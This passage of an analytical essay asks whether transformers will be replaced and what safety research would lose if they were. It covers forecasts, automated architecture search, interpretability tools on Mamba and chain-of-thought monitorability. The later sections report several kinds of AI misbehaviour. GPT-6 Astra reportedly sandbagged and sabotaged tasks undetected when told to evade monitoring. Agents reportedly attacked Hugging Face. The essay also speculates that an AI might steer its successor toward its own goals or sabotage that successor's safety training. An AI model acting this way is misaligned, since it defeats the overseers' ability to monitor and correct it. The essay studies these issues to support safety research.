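with the sum running over all tokens i up to t. This is a weighted sum of values in which each weight depends on how well a key matches the query, as in attention, but with gradual fading in place of the softmax. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a 2024 proof by Gu and Tri Dao that state-space models and attention are two views of the same computation. A definition based on the formula could therefore make even Mamba "Transformer-like".

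A judge also has to know what the best models contain. Developers of closed models rarely disclose this, so Rush could have won without any outsider knowing.

### What the forecasting markets say

Manifold traders put the chance that Frankle wins at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Metaculus has a similar question with the same deadline, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. Its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in 2025, reached 98% by November 2025, and stood at 98% on 9 November 2026. The gap between the two sites is not just due to the dates, since Metaculus had reached 98% before Manifold's April figure. Manifold's traders are betting on how two people will settle a vague agreement, while the Metaculus question is directly about transformers. Neither crowd is large, with 129 traders on Manifold and 20 forecasters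 on Metaculus.

Other questions show how much the definition matters:

- A complete break: Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* required a rival at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. In December 2025, traders gave the transformer a 97% chance of surviving by that standard. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which had 66 forecasters, stood at 94% the month before.
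- A substantial change: Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* also accepts a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" or a diffusion model, but not a mixture of experts. The new model must be much better in some important respect and about as good as ordinary transformers at most other tasks. The chance of this by the end of 2026 stood at 28% in May.
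- A change in the long run: Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can.) This question counts linear attention as attention, so a model like Kimi K3 would qualify as a transformer.

Traders disagree even about whether existing designs meet a market's criteria. In the second of these markets, an automated trader put the chance at 75% because it judged that Mamba-3, published in March 2026, met all of them. Another trader replied that it should reread the criteria. A Manifold market on whether transformers will lose their dominance across deep learning before 2028 stood at 15% in April 2026, but it had only six traders, so that number means little.

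Theoretical results give some reason to expect partial replacement. Dubach cites a proof by Keles and colleagues that attention cannot be computed in less than quadratic time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof does not settle whether language requires attention. But Alman and Yu proved that every alternative that runs in less than quadratic time falls short on certain tasks, which Dubach considers the strongest mathematical argument for hybrids. Their result matters commercially only if customers need those tasks. Dubach also quotes a more hopeful view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bets that another architecture will improve on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

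### LeCun's forecast

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at Davos in January 2025 that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge within three to five years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that language models lacked four abilities he considers essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, remembering things persistently, reasoning, and planning complex actions. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes his prediction that nobody "in their right mind" would go on using such models as the main part of an AI system.

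Language models have since become much better at reasoning and planning without a change of paradigm, which weakens two of his four reasons. Persistent memory is still a weak point because the largest published experiments with weights that change during use involve small models. Fortune (2026) reported that speakers at Davos a year later still disagreed about how close current models are to human intelligence.

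LeCun's alternative is JEPA, which predicts compressed representations instead of words or pixels. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes JEPA as part of a decades-long effort to build loosely brain-inspired systems that learn more effectively than language models. If JEPA succeeded, it could still use a transformer, as V-JEPA 2 does. But the weights would be new, and mechanisms for copying text would be less useful in a model that learned from video.

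### Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom and doom 1* that language models will never become AGI and that somebody will eventually discover the kind of learning algorithm the human brain uses. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain must fit into the human genome. Yet with this one brain design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. Language models, by contrast,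 get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text, which he thinks also limits them.

He expects the new kind of AI to learn from random initial weights, with about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. A single gaming graphics card might be enough. Once the approach is clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of further research would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people in nearly every field. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. Such a system would inherit neither the architecture nor the weights of current models. It would also be less likely to converge on the same mechanisms, because it would not learn by predicting text.

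One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that such delays happen, but not that the algorithm exists. His argument from the brain is stronger, although some readers of the essay doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding a simple core.

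Another critic pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without greatly exceeding it. This suggests that all these models share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. But they also learn from similar text by the same method, next-token prediction, so the bottleneck could lie in the method. Their similar performance is therefore stronger evidence against a much better layer than against a better way of learning.

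Falling computing prices could help a search for brain-like algorithms. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, around a tenth of the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. A participant in the discussion estimated that this much computation costs about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many research groups could then afford to experiment at that scale. The same participant thought that such considerations alone could not justify a probability above about 25% for AGI within ten years.

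In reply to Byrnes, another safety researcher estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that developers will have built it essentially by scaling language models, including reinforcement learning on top of them. The estimate was tentative, but the researcher could not imagine going above 90% or below 30%. The researcher also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress happening before AI fully automates AI research.

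The choice between language models and a new paradigm may also be less strict than Byrnes suggests. A reply to *Foom and doom 1* argues that developers could combine a brain-like algorithm with language models, or train it on far more imitation than a human brain gets. That would make the transition more gradual, and the new system could inherit old weights, or at least skills that existing models can express in text.

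### The argument from Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that it must therefore be far away. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which things that have lasted a long time can expect to last a long time more. If a paradigm is t years old, the probability that it lasts at least another x years is

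P = t/(t + x).

The formula follows if we are observing the paradigm at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its whole life is then t/u years, which is longer than t + x whenever u is less than t/(t + x). The probability of that is t/(t + x).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. It has an even chance of lasting nine more years and a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting three more, so the chance that something supersedes it within three years is 25%. Alexander notes that three years is also about how long people who expect language models to become AGI think that will take.

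The result depends heavily on how one defines the paradigm. Alexander lists several landmarks leading to current models, and the table gives the formula's results for the later ones.

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | Superseded within 3 years | Superseded within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
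| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Long reasoning before an answer (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |

Alexander compares this list to an evolutionary tree, in which a new paradigm branches off at one of the landmarks and keeps what came before it. If developers found a better method than human feedback, they could apply it to a transformer with existing weights, but almost nothing would carry over if they replaced deep learning. By this formula, the changes that would preserve the most are also the most likely.

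Even for a single technology, it is unclear when to start counting its age. Researchers invented the LSTM in 1997, so it was 20 years old when the transformer appeared in 2017. The formula then gives a 13% chance that something would supersede the LSTM by 2020. Counting from 2014, when LSTMs began to succeed at translation, raises that chance to 50%. If the transformer's age likewise runs from 2020, when all the leading language models used it, its 25% chance of being superseded applies to the next two years instead of three.

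The wager offers a rough test of the formula against people's forecasts. The table shows the probability that the transformer would still lead on 1 January 2027, with its age counted from June 2017.

| Date of forecast | Formula | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 77% | 72% | |
| August 2025 | 86% | | 56% |
| November 2025 | 88% | 98% | |
| April 2026 | 93% | | 64% |
| November 2026 | 98% | 98% | |

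The last row is uninformative because almost no time remained. But in November 2025, Metaculus forecasters were much more confident than the formula. They could see that no one had trained a very different model at the largest scale and that preparing one takes time, while the formula uses only age. Manifold's values may be lower because traders were unsure how Rush and Frankle would treat hybrids.

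It may also be better to measure a paradigm's age in accumulated research effort than in years. Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate. If effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so, the total will nearly triple between 2026 and 2029. Applying the formula to that total raises the chance of a new paradigm by 2029 from 25% to 66%. But this assumes that the next paradigm is no harder to find than the last, and that researchers are looking for it. Much of their effort goes into improving transformers. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to largely abandon architecture search in favour of better reinforcement learning.

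Alexander makes a second argument that fits poorly with the first. He thinks that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then continue scaling with whichever worked. On this view, the transformer is much more likely to be superseded once progress stalls, whereas the formula gives it the same 10% chance in the coming year whether or not progress has stalled. The second argument is more plausible, since it explains why developers have adopted hybrids, which save money without much risk, but have kept more radical designs at a small scale.

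### What automated searches have found

Most of these forecasts assume that people do the research, but AI systems have already begun to search for new architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose new linear-attention layers, write the code, train small networks and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU hours and produced 106 designs that outperformed human-designed ones in its tests.

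It carried out most of the search with networks of about 20 million parameters and the later tests with about 340 million. Kimi K3 is over 8,000 times as large as the larger networks. In a search this broad, some designs also appear to succeed by chance. If results varied randomly by about 1% between runs, the best of 1,773 designs with no real advantage would look about 3.4% better than the original. None of the 106 designs appears in the layers of the leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues describe.

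Google's AlphaEvolve contributed to a leading model, Gemini. Its Gemini models write many versions of a program, and the system uses automatic tests to select which versions they modify next. According to Dubach, AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's kernels by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so no speedup of that kernel could have saved more than that. The new kernel performs the same computation as the old one, so it makes Gemini's existing architecture cheaper to keep using and does not introduce a new one.

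AlphaEvolve does well where a program can check an answer quickly. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it improved on the best known solution about 20% of the time. A model architecture is much harder to check, because testing it properly takes a large training run.

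In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line script that lets an agent change a model's training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep what works. Karpathy applied it to code he had already tuned to match the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 model, as quickly as possible. The agent found about 20 improvements that also worked in larger models and together reduced the training time by 11%. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported that after 37 overnight experiments, a model with 0.8 billion parameters outperformed one with 1.6 billion.

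An agent can run 288 five-minute experiments in a day, far more than a person would. But such short runs favor whatever helps early in training, and an early advantage can disappear later, as it did in Qiao and colleagues' hybrids. A design that needed longer training to overtake the transformer would perform worse than it in every one of these tests.

### How much research do AI systems do?

Automation appears to be spreading quickly, according to the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

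In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. None of these measurements specifically covers inventing architectures. They suggest that agents are much better at carrying out a research plan than at judging what is worth pursuing, and a search for a new paradigm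 depends heavily on that judgement.

### Would automated researchers choose a radical successor?

Cheaper small experiments would remove only part of the cost of finding a better design. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas on small models for $10,000 each, then tries the best five on large models for $20 million each. The total is $110 million. If agents cut the cost of the small tests by 90%, the total falls only to $101 million. The company could instead spend the savings on testing ten times as many ideas, but it could still try only five on large models. Agents would help much more if they could predict from small experiments which designs will succeed in large ones, or write fast kernels for an unfamiliar design before its first large trial.

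They would also need to propose such designs. An agent learns about architectures from published papers and code, and most of the recent ones concern transformers. It gets the clearest rewards for changes that each improve an existing program on their own, like those Karpathy's agent found. A design whose parts work only in combination offers no such reward until all the parts are in place. Lo and Zhao's model implies that a faster search sooner finds designs that do well on whatever the evaluator measures. Developers who test candidates only on current benchmarks and chips would therefore mostly get better transformers.

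However, developers can change the evaluator. They could reserve some compute for unfamiliar designs and judge each by how quickly it improves with scale instead of by its first score. Agents also don't need to build a career on a safe topic, and they can work on an unpromising idea for as long as someone pays for the chips. People have often neglected such ideas because their time was scarce.

Opinions differ on how much AI will help researchers find the next paradigm. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that transformers will not become transformative AI but will speed up the discovery of whatever replaces them. It forecasts transformative AI within two to ten years. Byrnes thinks that language models will help researchers only as software libraries and search engines do. Dubach is fairly confident that people will not design the next architecture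 without AI, but expects it to succeed only if it suits the available hardware.

AI systems might eventually have their own reasons to prefer similar successors. A system that wanted the next model to share its goals would have more control over the result if it further trained or converted its own weights than if it started from random ones, and a radically new architecture would make the outcome harder to predict. This is speculative, but developers have a comparable reason to prefer familiar designs, because they know from experience how such models respond to training. Automated research could let both explore unfamiliar designs more than before. In the next few years, though, agents will probably do more to improve transformers and hybrids than to replace them, because ideas for those designs are the easiest to test and the quickest to put to use.

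## What would safety research lose if mechanisms were not inherited?

Only some safety methods depend on a model's mechanisms. Evaluations test behaviour, for example by checking whether an agent cheats when it has the chance. Preference training, which uses ratings of answers, and training on written principles rely on a training procedure. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside the network. The table shows how each method would fare with four kinds of successor.

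| What the method depends on | Hybrid | Diffusion model | Latent-reasoning model | Different learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Works unchanged | Tests can run, but may predict less |
| A training procedure | Works unchanged | Needs estimated probabilities | Works on answers, not on hidden steps | Ratings might carry over; written principles might not |
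| Readable reasoning | Mostly survives | Partly survives | Shrinks or disappears | Probably lost |
| Internal structure | Tools must also read the new memory | Familiar layers, but heads also use later text | Tools need refitting for each loop | General ideas may survive; known circuits probably don't |

An evaluation needs only a system that accepts tasks and produces answers or actions, so the same test software can run on almost any design. What the results predict is less certain. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might not show how a system with a different learning algorithm will treat its users. A new design may also need new tests. Developers usually put their instructions at the start of the input, so a hybrid that recalls distant text poorly might follow them for an hour and then stop.

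Preference training makes good answers more probable relative to bad ones. An autoregressive model gives the probability of an answer r to a prompt p exactly, as

log π(r | p) = Σ log π(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

In a masked diffusion model, a token's probability depends on which other tokens are still hidden, so developers have to estimate a response's total probability from several random masking patterns. This makes training noisier but doesn't change its purpose. Hybrids can go through ordinary post-training, but a developer who converts a finished assistant into a hybrid would have to repeat the safety tests, because conversion may weaken what post-training taught the model. A brain-like system of the kind Byrnes expects might learn from ratings as rewards, but written principles would help only if it could already read.

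Interpretability researchers would lose their findings more easily than their tools. A list of what each feature and attention head does applies to one set of weights, so researchers lose it whenever developers start again from random weights, even if the new model is an ordinary transformer. Convergence between models still gives them a good idea of what to look for. They lose the tools only if the new design computes in a way that the tools can't analyze.

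### Transformer tools applied to Mamba

Researchers began testing this soon after Mamba appeared. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three tools to Mamba and RWKV, another network with a fixed-size memory. One tool, steering, takes the average internal vector for answers that show some behaviour, subtracts the average for answers that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Adding a vector to the fixed-size memory also worked, and made RWKV tell a story in French. Combining the two methods was only slightly more effective than using one.

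The other two tools needed little change. The "tuned lens", which guesses the next token from the internal values at each layer, became more accurate with depth, as it does in transformers. The third tool was a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal values. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name Bob, then trained probes on prompts about Alice, which the models answered correctly. The probes could still pick out the correct answer in Bob's prompts. Safety researchers want to be able to do this when a model's answer contradicts information it has computed internally.

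Tracing a whole circuit took more adaptation. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how a 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes a story in which Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The correct completion is Lucas. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, but in Mamba both the short convolution and the memory do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced the convolution's input, which also feeds the memory, with values from an altered story.

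The search pointed to layer 39 of 48 as the main bottleneck. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could make the model output a different name by changing the internal values there. They also found that the convolution moves each name one token forward, but could not explain why. This resembles the delay that Wang and colleagues found in Mamba's induction mechanism. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe their results as initial evidence that circuit tools work on Mamba, since they studied one task in one small model.

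Some tools needed new mathematics. Relevance propagation divides the credit for an output among the inputs so that the shares add up to the total, and *MambaLRP* (2024) had to tailor the method to Mamba's layers to preserve that sum. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrote each layer as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, which let researchers use explanation methods designed for attention. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) improved Mamba's performance by steering selected groups of internal values, but left open whether the approach works in very large models.

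### Looking in the wrong place

A tool can run without errors on a new design and still miss much of what the model computes. Wang and Reid tested this in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had developed for transformers earlier that year. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's internal vector would change the model's final vector, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an internal vector by the resulting matrix gives a list of words that the model is close to producing at that point.

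In one prompt, Mamba-2 has to name the country on the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and the model represents "Seattle" as an intermediate step, although the prompt never mentions the city. In the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 words while the model processes "its northern border", but in the recurrent memory at one layer, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt.

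Wang and Reid scored how reliably the lens recovered such intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for Mamba-2 on five kinds of task.

| Task | Residual stream only | Memory only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
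| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

A researcher who applied the lens only where it works in transformers would have missed much of this content. The memory doesn't contain everything either. When a question mentioned the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never among the memory's top 100 words.

Editing the concepts worked less well than reading them. When Wang and Reid replaced one intermediate concept with another, the three Mamba models gave the answer that followed from the new concept in only 6 or 7 of 90 cases. Pythia, a transformer of similar size, did so in 5, so Mamba's design is probably not the cause. A new editing method brought the substituted concept into Mamba-2's five most probable next words in 333 of 335 cases, up from 114. But the models often repeated the concept instead of using it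 to answer the question. For example, if "Newton" replaced "Einstein" as the concept in a question about the scientist's first name, a model might answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

The lens is less complete for hybrids, which matter more commercially. In Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba and attention layers, the lens read the residual stream and the Mamba memory but not the KV cache, which the attention layers use to retrieve distant text. In the residual stream alone, it beat a simpler, older lens on only one of six kinds of task. But the Mamba layers provided a new place to intervene. When Wang and Reid inserted a word into the memory and prompted Nemotron to name it, the word was the model's top prediction in 93 of 99 cases, while inserting it into the residual stream never worked.

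Looped models create a different problem because the same layer runs several times. Standard recording software keeps only the values from the last pass and gives no warning. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), a companion study, treated every pass as a separate layer. Even then, a lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three of the model's four loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. Ouro rebuilds these concepts in each loop, so an edit had no lasting effect unless the researchers repeated it in every remaining loop.

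In Huginn, a smaller group of layers ran 16 times, and each lens worked over only about two passes. Huginn's designers trained it for latent reasoning, but Wang and Reid cite an earlier study that found little evidence of a readable chain of thought in its internal values. That negative result is hard to interpret, because an unsuitable lens can miss a chain of thought that is there.

Fitting the lens to the 27-billion-parameter transformer in this study took about three hours on at most three chips. If developers trained an ordinary transformer from new random weights, researchers could therefore fit a new lens within a day. With a new architecture, they would first have to find out where in the model to look and how to tell when the lens has failed. All the Mamba and looped models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the one hybrid had 30 billion, so nobody knows how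 much harder this is for a frontier model.

### Why readable reasoning depends on the architecture

In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers as the model processes a token. Attention lets a layer use earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it have computed for them. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A model with 100 layers therefore has to put intermediate results into text when a task takes 1,000 successive steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable, and that its benefit for safety was a coincidence.

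Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure how much reasoning a design allows between written tokens, based on an idea from Google DeepMind researchers called "opaque serial depth". A simple version counts how many layers a computation can pass through in a row without becoming text. The table applies this count to a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens.

| Design | Longest chain of layers without text |
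|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| The same layers run four times per token | 400 |
| The top layer's vector passes to the bottom layer at the next token | 1,000,000 |

A model of the last kind could in principle reason throughout its answer without writing any of that reasoning down. Looping is a much smaller change if the number of loops is fixed. But some looped designs save memory by sharing one KV cache between loops. If an early loop can then read what a late loop stored for a previous token, the chain of unwritten reasoning can grow with the length of the text, even if the model runs few loops per token.

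Hybrids keep most of the bottleneck. Each linear-attention layer passes its running matrix from token to token without text, but the matrix goes to the same layer, not a lower one. The matrix update is simple enough to compute in parallel, so it adds little depth, though it may allow some record-keeping that a transformer would have to do in words. In a diffusion model, the bottleneck remains if only tokens pass from one round of filling gaps to the next. But the text may be a less useful record, because the model can settle on its conclusion before it fills in the reasoning.

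The bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that written reasoning is honest or complete. A model can do short calculations internally, and training can teach it to leave things out. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, an opportunity they called "fragile". According to Gizmodo, their co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, among them chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

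### GPT-6 Astra

That warning became relevant to a frontier model a year later. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Astra is almost certainly far larger than the looped models that research groups have published. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports Pachocki's reply that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

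In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was true at most output lengths, according to the model card as quoted by The Stack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. It also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did, but concludes that developers need ways to check a model's aims besides reading its reasoning.

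These results don't show that looping caused the decline. Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It lets a model do more computation before each token, so the model may need to write less, but a larger ordinary transformer has the same effect. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, including training. A model that is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning could learn to hide it. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

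To separate these causes, a developer would have to train similar models with and without loops and compare how much a monitor could detect. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share such evidence.

Several critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warning that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up later. Kahn reports that some people fear competitors would copy the technique and take it further, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called for an industry standard. The commercial incentive is strong. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping doesn't itself save arithmetic,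 so the saving probably comes from smaller models or shorter written reasoning. Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to read.

Losing this text would make incidents harder to investigate. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Evaluations could have shown that the agents were capable of such an attack, but not why they carried it out.

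### Do language models provide evidence about more advanced AI?

If the first dangerous AI works very differently from current models, safety research on language models might be largely wasted. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2023, makes this case. It argues that the case for catastrophic risk concerns systems that can model the world, pursue goals and plan in secret as humans can. On this view, if language models seem unable to do these things, that shows only that they are a different kind of system. The post compares inferring the behaviour of AGI from language models to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win an ethics debate with a human.

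The argument is most persuasive as a warning about architecture. The post describes a hypothetical developer who correctly concludes that current models are safe and later makes a small change to remove some limitation. The change also removes the property the safety argument depended on, but the developer still thinks of the system as an ordinary language model. Looping could be such a change, since it looks like a modest way to save money but loosens the bottleneck that makes reasoning readable.

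The post's premise has held up less well. It claims that developers could scale up language models a thousandfold with the training methods of the time without producing agency. By 2026, agents built on language models had attacked a company without being instructed to. Developers had added far more reinforcement learning since the post, which made its claim only about existing methods, so its defenders could say this was the change they feared. But the resulting systems are still recognisably language models, which makes it harder to argue that studying language models provides almost no evidence about dangerous AI.

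Greenblatt objected at the time that AI no smarter than people could already transform research, because it would be fast and cheap. If it were also trustworthy, it could do more safety research in a year than people had ever done. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while still needing text for any serious planning, in which case monitors could read its plans. Another commenter thought this much more likely, because developers prefer designs they can train in parallel, and these can do only limited reasoning between tokens. A reader who defended the post replied that developers were not on course to make written reasoning reliable. The post's author conceded that the title might be overstated, but still argued that the algorithms inside current models need not resemble those of an AGI.

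Researchers who defend work on language models also argue that much of it would transfer directly. They could rerun evaluations and repeat experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault such as deceptiveness. Even if the results changed, researchers would already know from the earlier experiments which questions to ask and how to set up a fair test. Splitting a network's activity into features that are rarely active might also work in a different kind of AI, because any system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it at a time.

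The main objection to direct transfer is that a different learning algorithm may generalise differently. A fault that researchers train into a new system might not resemble one that arises on its own, and a system that is better at recognising tests could behave well only during them. Repeating the experiments also takes time, and safety researchers might have to redo years of work in months if Byrnes is right that little research separates the first relevant results from superintelligence.

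The indirect argument for studying language models is that they could shorten that work. They will probably help to design, train and test whatever replaces them. A model with hostile aims could sabotage its successor's safety training, whereas a trustworthy one could monitor the new system and rerun old experiments quickly. The trustworthy model would also need to try hard at tasks whose results people can't easily check, and to admit when it had failed. This argument applies even if the successor shares no weights or mechanisms with the models that help to build it. However, those models could speed up the development of the new system as much as the research on making it safe.
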